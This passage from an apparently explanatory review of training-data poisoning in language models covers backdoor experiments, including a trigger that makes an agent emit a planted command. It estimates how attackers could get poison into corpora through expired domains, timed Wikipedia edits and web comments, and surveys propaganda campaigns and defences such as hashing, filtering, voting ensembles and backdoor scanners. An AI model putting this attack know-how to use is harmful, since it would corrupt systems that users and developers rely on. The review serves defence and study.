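| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 250 documents, the planted command never appeared in any of five runs, which included the other trigger at all three model sizes. The lowest dose that affected the largest model was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of its corpus. At that dose, the command appeared for about 14 of the 1,000 prompts (1.4%) and in roughly 22 of 32,000 attempts (0.07%). The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny and comes from a single run.

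The bottom row shows that a single run can establish little. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in the middle-sized model and less than 1% in the other two. Neither the share or number of poisoned documents nor the size of the model explains this pattern. Even at a share of 0.1%, results from three runs of the largest model with this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The documents were also much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues. All 2,500 made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is about 500,000 tokens in total, or 200 per document. They had almost no effect, even though a slightly smaller total of 420,000 tokens reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

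The experiments differ in at least two other ways that could explain this. An agent has to reproduce one exact command in a suitable place, whereas a gibberish attack succeeds with almost any nonsense. Hu and colleagues also measured their result after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs before it. Planting an action may also take a fixed number of documents, only a much larger one. Testing this would require repeating the runs several times at each size with the same number of documents.

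### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In Hu and colleagues' main runs, larger models were much more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues saw that pattern for only one of their four behaviours, repeating prompts. Evidence on much larger models comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful. The harmful examples contained answers to dangerous requests, politically biased news commentary, or code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave a certain year.

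The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the dangerous answers and the political bias. If the paper's logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 to the score for dangerous answers and 0.09 to the score for bias. For the flawed code, the only backdoor of the three, the estimate was about 0.06 and not statistically significant.

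Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception. Its larger models learned less of the dangerous answers and the bias than its smaller ones did. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained the family may explain this, or that the smallest model may have been unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets.

These results apply only loosely to pretraining. The lowest share of poison that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. Bowen and colleagues also used models that had already gone through safety training, and that training may be easier to undo in a larger model.

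One pretraining experiment found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poison's effect after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a preference for one name over another, without a trigger, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model, of 65 million parameters, chose the planted name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the gap was 7.4 points, or about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. Post-training may remove a mild preference more easily than a specific command, but the models, data and training methods differ too much between the studies to be sure. A developer can't assume that a larger model is safer or that it is always more vulnerable.

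### False beliefs

Poisoning that makes a model give false answers without a trigger is a particular worry in medicine. NYU Langone, an academic medical centre in New York, reports that its researchers simulated an attack on the Pile by adding AI-written medical misinformation. Their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, found that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, puts the increase in harmful responses at 4.8%. Scores on standard tests did not change, so those tests could not identify the poisoned models.

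In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or about 35,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. The medical result shows that a small share of poisoned data can do harm, but not that a few hundred documents would be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

False beliefs are also harder to measure than gibberish, because a model can give a false answer without acting on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight existing models on false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements for each false fact. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

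They then tested whether the false facts affected decisions. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with poisoned models than with models trained on true statements. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the rate rose from 1.1% to 2.8%.

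The damage could also extend beyond the planted fact. In Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, false picks rose by 10.3 points but correct picks fell by 26.4, because a mixture of true and false answers often led the model to a third city. A model could also answer correctly when asked directly and still make a wrong decision. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that changed from the true capital to the false one.

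Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem when they trained a model on real misinformation, Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts. It often did so without repeating the false number. The poisoned passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far higher share than in the pretraining experiments.

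When the researchers retrained the capital-city models on true statements, the models gave the right capitals again, but their decisions did not fully recover. A developer who checked the repair only by asking for the capital of France would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

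## Estimating how many poisoned documents reach the corpus

The researchers who measured how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model put those documents into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get them past a crawler, a text extraction program and several filters, or into a source that developers already trust.

### Sources that change after someone has checked them

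In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two weaknesses in trusted sources. One affects image datasets such as LAION-400M, whose users download the images themselves, often years after the dataset's makers checked them. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

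Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. An attacker could have rented enough of these domains for $60 a year to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, which would have been more than enough for an attack. In a simulation on their own copy, the researchers replaced 1,000 images and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases, even though the researchers had left all the captions unchanged.

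To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, they rented some of the expired domains and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, but found no sign of a real attack. They warned the maintainers, who then added a fingerprint of each image to six datasets so that users can detect a swap. Text corpora built from Common Crawl don't have this weakness because the archive stores the text itself.

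The other weakness affects Wikipedia. Developers don't usually crawl the live site, because Wikipedia forbids it and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches an article during those minutes, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently. An outsider can roughly predict when the program will reach each article.

Carlini and colleagues estimated how often such an edit would succeed from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits themselves. About 32% of the reversals they found came more than an hour after the edit. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article and was still there at the latest. On this cautious count, 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the copy.

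At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 into one copy, and Wikipedia would probably notice. Carlini and colleagues expect that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would keep the real rate lower. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again. For Wikipedias in 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on.

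A developer who chose Wikipedia for its reliability would therefore still be exposed to this attack. Recording that a document came from Wikipedia is not enough to rule out a bad edit. The developer would also need to know which version of the article it was and how long that version had lasted.

### Comments on other people's websites

Most of a modern corpus comes from ordinary web pages. An attacker can't edit those pages but can often post a comment under them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimates how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus.

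The researchers simulated the attack on pages from one of Common Crawl's 2025 archives, without posting anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments with texts of about 37 words that favoured one company over another, then processed the pages with the text extraction and filters that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. The table shows the share that passed each stage, out of those that passed the previous one.

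| Stage | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together keep about 5.5% of the pages. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

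In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models output gibberish. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible for someone with automated commenting software.

The figure of 190,000 overstates the work in one way, because an attacker would skip the pages without comments, leaving only about 6,300. It understates the work in other ways. Graf and colleagues counted every page with comments as open to an attacker, but in a separate count, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted posts from people without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some posts. And because all the pages came from an existing crawl, the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker posts.

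The comparison with 250 documents also favors the attacker, because Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, matching their 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments. To get that many, an attacker would have to try more than six million pages, about 210,000 of them with comments. Nobody has tested whether 250 pages with one short comment each would be enough to plant a backdoor.

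Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's corpus (0.067% of documents). But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, or about 75 million pages in an archive the size of the November 2026 crawl.

The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score a whole page, and a comment is usually a small part of it. This may also be why the survival rate did not rise significantly when the researchers had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

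### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Buying space on other people's websites through automatic advertising networks does not appear to be an easier way to get text into Common Crawl. These networks load an advertisement only after a visitor's browser has run the scripts on the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running, most of the slots filled, but browsers keep these advertisements in separate frames, and none of the text that a crawler could extract came from an advertiser.

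They also tested the effect of rewriting web pages before training by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages that contained different kinds of poison. Planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of 257 pages, but planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 pages. A rewriting model is supposed to keep a page's meaning, which includes any false claims. Rewriting therefore protects well against crude backdoors but poorly against propaganda.

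### What the comments did to trained models

To test whether such comments affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Olmo 3's web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. The planted texts favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the planted favourite than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

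| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The poison shifted the preferences of base models of every size. At the lower dose, larger models shifted more, but they were also trained on more poisoned tokens. Post-training then removed most of the shift in the two largest models at both doses. The remaining shift may be noise, since each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons.

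These doses are also far above what a few hundred comments could supply. Even the lower dose, 0.001% of the largest model's corpus, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. The researchers used only 40 different texts for each pair of companies, so each text must have appeared in the largest model's training data hundreds of times at the lower dose and tens of thousands of times at the higher one. Deduplication might remove many of the copies from a real corpus.

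### Two opposite trends with size

Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their agents, where the planted command appeared far more often in larger models after post-training. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association. But that doesn't explain why the preference for Citroën faded.

The trigger may explain the difference. Clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. A preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which post-training is meant to change. But the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger and still survived post-training. Some backdoors also fade more in larger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and for one type it reports persistence of up to 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters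 and only 4% in one with 1.5 billion.

A larger dose can't explain the result either, because Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest and still kept less of the poison's effect. The kind of text might matter more. Graf and colleagues repeated a few short opinions, while Hu and colleagues used many different documents.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Most of the fading took place below 709 million parameters, where Hu and colleagues tested only one model. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shift at the higher dose rose slightly, from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Researchers would have to plant both kinds of behaviour in the same set of models to settle the question, preferably ones much larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

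### Text from training and text from live search

People have already tried to poison chatbots outside the laboratory, but it is often hard to tell what their attempts affected. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page may have learned it in training or found it by searching the web while answering, as many chatbots do. Search results are added to the prompt and don't change the model's parameters, so the operator can correct the error by blocking the page. A claim learned in training stays until someone trains the model further.

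Timing often shows whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it by searching. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist whose article falsely named its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours after the article was published. That is far too soon for a developer to have crawled the page, trained a model on it and released the model, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching.

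A better-known case came in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) explains that members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had been spreading a joke about Vice President Vance dying of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one post dated the president's death to 7 June and gave Vance's age as 205. Dellinger reported the error on 25 June, less than three weeks after that date, which is again too short a time for a model to have been trained on the joke. DuckDuckGo's AI tools also run on models from other companies. The false answer has since disappeared.

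The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the posts are clearly satire. Human readers can see that, but DuckDuckGo's software summarised the joke as news. The posts could still enter a training corpus later, alongside a huge amount of accurate text about the president. TechRadar objects that campaigns like this add to the misinformation that critics of AI already complain about.

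Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, targets the training of AI models. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major American AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage" on it. They give website owners links to code containing deliberate errors, hoping that crawlers will collect it. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the project also aims to draw attention to how vulnerable models are.

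Futurism could not say how many websites had joined or whether AI companies could easily remove the faulty code. There are reasons to doubt that the project will do much damage. C4's rule against curly brackets, which also proved useful for FineWeb, would remove pages of code in many programming languages. Carlini and colleagues distinguish random errors, which large models tolerate well, from small amounts of text designed to cause one specific mistake. Models already train on a lot of code with accidental errors. An attacker would probably need to supply a substantial share of the code in the corpus to make a model worse at programming in general, since the finding that a fixed number of documents is enough comes from experiments with specific planted behaviours.

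### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It also cites a February 2025 report in which the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers. Some researchers call this "LLM grooming".

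In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based news network, which had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, 33% of the time. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But the audit could not show whether any of the claims came from training, and its summary refers to search results and "retrieved data" as well as web crawlers.

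*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower figure. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

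They also offer a different explanation, arguing that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets had not covered. They call such a gap a data void. They would have expected citations across all kinds of questions if the network had changed the models. But thirteen questions are too few to rule out such a change, and a model could have absorbed a claim without citing its source.

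Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can invent a story precisely so that no reliable outlet has covered it. In October 2026, GDI, an organisation that studies online disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). On contested topics, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

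The figures of 5%, 33% and 70% therefore mostly reflect which questions the researchers asked. Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier audits overstated the problem because they used too few questions and models. They built an automated system for larger audits and found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

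The language of the question also matters. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find their sources. The rate did not rise as the election approached. An answer can cite such a source without endorsing it, so these figures are not comparable with rates that count repeated claims.

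Evidence about training has to come from the corpus or from a model that cannot search the web. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined both in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). By November 2025 Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English site, up from 37 a year earlier. That is far more than 250, but less than one in 50,000 of the pages in a single month's crawl, and the pages would still have to pass each developer's filters. Deduplication might also remove many of them, because the network republishes other sites' articles.

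DFRLab then tested the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced most of a Chinese state broadcaster's press release.

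The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab correctly concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in a model's training data. But the test can't show that the pages were missing, because models seldom reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training data. The RT result is good evidence that state propaganda entered the training data of a major model. But a model can reproduce an article without treating its claims as true, so we can infer little from the result about how that model would answer a question about Ukraine.

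DFRLab could not run the test on the Pravda network itself, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. Nobody has yet shown that training on those articles changed a model. Even so, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, from its training data. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way.

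## Defending a corpus against poisoned documents

The developers of TildeOpen could leave out the Pravda network because researchers had already identified its domains. No such list would exist for most planted text, so developers also need defences against attackers nobody has noticed. They can apply these defences while collecting text, while screening it, during training and afterwards.

### Checks at collection

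The simplest defence is to check that a file has not changed since someone approved it. A dataset's makers can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. Users can then discard any download whose hash doesn't match.

Carlini and colleagues recommended checking downloaded images against cryptographic hashes of the originals, but found that this discards many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original. Websites had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a harmful image with the same perceptual hash as the original. With either kind of hash, a match is no evidence that the original was clean. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure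 of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to prove which data a developer trained on, and leaves the search for poison in that data to other methods.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because an attacker can time an edit to land just before the copying program arrives. One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. The chance that a bad edit is in place when the program reaches the article is then roughly

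average time before editors remove it ÷ time the whole copy takes

Carlini and colleagues put the average time to remove a bad edit at 2.5 hours, so spreading the copy over 24 hours would keep out about 90% of bad edits. The other remedy is to hold the copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the vandalism in the copy to about a fifth. Both remedies weaken if an attacker keeps restoring the edit, and neither stops an edit that looks correct to the moderators.

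A general web crawl has no approved version to compare pages with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it would favour the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories on 150 sites, over a local newspaper whose report appears once.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three checks aimed at planted comments, none of which its researchers tested:

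- Extraction programs could remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Few pages have comments, so this would cost little text.
- Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Halving the weight halves the expected number of poisoned documents, but an attacker can make up for that by posting twice as much. Applied to whole forums and question-and-answer sites, the rule would also cost a lot of useful writing.
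- Developers could compare versions of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Many addresses in each crawl are new to the archive, however, and those pages have no earlier version.

Governments have turned some of these ideas into official advice. On 22 May 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners abroad (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the guidance document, tells dataset makers to publish hashes and to download their sources again periodically to look for changes. It tells sites like Wikipedia to randomise or delay their copies. It tells developers to keep a signed record of every change to their data, where they can add entries but not alter old ones. It also tells buyers of datasets and models to ask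 for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material, though this does not cover material nobody has discovered.

The agencies call filtering at the scale of web crawls "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that cannot check the data properly not to use it. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on the amount of clean text, which undermines this suggestion.

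### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a crawl of a billion, and the developer wants fewer than 250 to remain. If *P* is the number of poisoned documents, a filter has to catch a share greater than

1 − 250/*P*

| Poisoned documents | Share the filter must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% |
| 1 million | 99.975% |

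The target of 250, from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, is itself only a rough guide.

False alarms matter much less. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of good documents, the developer loses a million of them. Only about one in 100 flagged documents would be poisoned, but the developer can drop them all without reading them. Ettinger and colleagues discarded about two thirds of their remaining web documents in the last selection step for Olmo 3, so even a false-alarm rate of several per cent would be acceptable.

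A developer can measure a filter's catch rate only on poisoned documents that someone has already found or made. An attacker will probably write all 10,000 documents in a similar way, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss most of them. A filter that caught 97.5% of test documents might therefore stop most campaigns completely but let through nearly all the documents from a few others.

Two checks that each catch just over 84% of poisoned documents can together match a single check that catches 97.5%, if they fail independently (0.158 × 0.158 ≈ 0.025). Two filters that both read the text will tend to miss the same documents. A check on where a document came from is more likely to miss different ones, so it is worth keeping evidence of origin even when the content filters are good.

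### How existing filters fared

Ordinary filters were not built to find poisoned documents, and tests show that they don't. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers, and checked a sample by hand. About two thirds of the code documents they checked contained an error, such as broken logic or the misuse of a real programming tool.

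They then ran the code through the published filters of StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Errors were almost as common in the checked samples that passed the filters (65.2%) as in the whole set (66.5%). The share of faulty prose that survived ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on whose filters they used. But the filters removed this prose because it resembled software manuals, and genuine manuals survived at similar rates, between 0.2% and 55.3%.

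Faulty code is a crude kind of poison, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on it. They therefore also tested the filters on three attacks that other researchers had shown to work on models, comparing each poisoned text with its clean original. The pass rates for poisoned and clean texts never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned texts passed more often.

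Another defense is to ask a language model whether each document is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their three human annotators. The models' agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 among the annotators.

Some machine-generated junk pages have already passed every stage. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that run tools for generating such pages. Zhang and colleagues also found one page in FineWeb after searching two crawls with more than 443 million documents. It came from a "tarpit", a maze of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time. A single page of nonsense will do no harm, but it shows that content from a hostile website can reach a published training corpus.

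Filters designed to detect poisoned data usually need more information than a pretraining corpus contains. For example, *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier filter that looks for words tied too closely to one label, such as a word that appears only in film reviews marked "positive". This filter needs labels, which web pages don't have.

### Learning from mostly untrusted data

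If screening fails, the training method might still limit the damage. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant proved that a small trusted dataset can make a much larger untrusted one usable, even when most of the larger dataset is false.

Suppose a town asks residents for the temperature at noon and receives 1,000 readings, of which only 100 come from honest residents. Those 100 cluster around the true temperature. Pranksters sent the other 900, which are enough to form only nine false clusters of about the same size. The town can therefore narrow the answer to about ten candidates, and it can usually pick the right one using a single reading from a thermometer it trusts.

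Charikar and colleagues call the first step list-decodable learning. The method returns a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. For estimating an average, let α be the share of real data, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the real data in any direction. Given at least *d*/α data points, where *d* is the number of measurements in each, the method returns a list whose length is at most a constant times 1/α. With high probability, at least one answer on the list is within

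*C* × σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average, where *C* is a fixed constant. If α is at least 0.51, one answer is enough. Nobody has to assume anything about the false data, which an attacker may have chosen after seeing the real data.

The second step, semi-verified learning, adds a few data points that someone has checked. Choosing between *m* candidates takes a number of checked points that grows only with the logarithm of *m*. For some simple models, one is enough. The condition is that the loss on an example *x* is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and depends only on a weighted sum of *x*'s features, changing no faster than that sum does. The method then finds weights whose average loss on real data exceeds the best possible by less than

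*C* × (*S* + *t*σ) × *r* / √α

with probability at least 1 − 1/*t*^*q*, for any positive *t*. Here *r* is the largest size allowed for the weights and *S* measures how much the real examples disagree about which way to adjust them. In this formula σ limits the spread of the real examples, measured by an average of *q*th powers, with *q* at least 2.

No developer is known to have pretrained a large model this way, and there are good reasons not to. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex. The guarantee also concerns average loss, which a backdoor barely affects because real text almost never contains the trigger. And the bounds can be too loose to be useful. For sorting examples into two classes, a standard task, Charikar and colleagues note that their bound is no better than what a model achieves by ignoring the data.

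The method also solves a different problem from the one pretraining developers have. It is strongest when real data is scarce, and its error doesn't shrink to zero as the share of false data does, but poison might make up only one document in 100,000 of a crawl. The checked examples have to come from the same distribution as the real data. Wikipedia wouldn't qualify, so a developer would have to draw pages from the crawl at random and verify each one.

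### Voting among separate models

A second kind of guarantee covers individual answers, including answers to prompts that contain a trigger. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into *k* parts, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. They train one model on each part and combine the models' answers by vote. An inserted example goes into exactly one part, so it can change at most one vote.

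If one vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the gap between them closes by two. For each input, the method can therefore tolerate

ρ = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

insertions or deletions, after subtracting one vote from the gap if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. The guarantee is that training on any dataset that differs from the actual one by at most ρ insertions and deletions would have given the same answer. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. If the actual dataset contains poison, the clean version is one of those nearby datasets, so the poison did not decide the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that this covers backdoors as well as poison without a trigger.

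The drawback is that each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The fourth column shows how many training images an attacker could insert or delete with the vote still provably correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood on half the images |
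|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Models can learn to recognize digits from 20 or 50 examples, but they need more for photographs. With photographs, adding models beyond a certain point weakened the guarantee because each one had learned too little.

Since ρ cannot exceed *k*/2, withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models, and 500 are enough only when they all agree. Splitting a corpus of 30 trillion tokens among 500 models leaves 60 billion tokens for each, which is the compute-optimal amount for a model with three billion parameters. A developer would therefore be replacing a frontier model with an ensemble of small ones, and 10,000 poisoned documents would still exceed the guarantee.

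Voting is harder to apply to text generation than to choosing one of ten labels, because a chatbot picks thousands of tokens in a row and well-trained models often disagree about wording. The vote would have to be decisive at every token for the whole answer to be safe. The proof also requires that training on the same data always produces exactly the same model, which is difficult to ensure across thousands of processors.

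Later versions improve the guarantees but don't change the overall conclusion. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern, which gives larger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason not to expect a breakthrough. If its conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method could offer, provided the voting models learn from as little data as possible.

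### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A developer who has already trained a model can look for a backdoor in the model itself. The oldest approach is to search for the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) looks for the string *m* that, placed in front of ordinary prompts *x*, gives the highest value of

Maliciousness(model's answer to *m* followed by *x*)

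The search can work without knowing the trigger, but it needs a program that classifies the planted behaviour as harmful. It could find a phrase that makes a model abusive, but it would not flag "seven velvet otters" if that phrase only produced a verse about pancakes. It might also miss a preference for one company's products.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes Bullwinkel and colleagues' "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner (2026), which relies on the suspect model having memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner lets the model write without a prompt and looks for the trigger in the output, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance.

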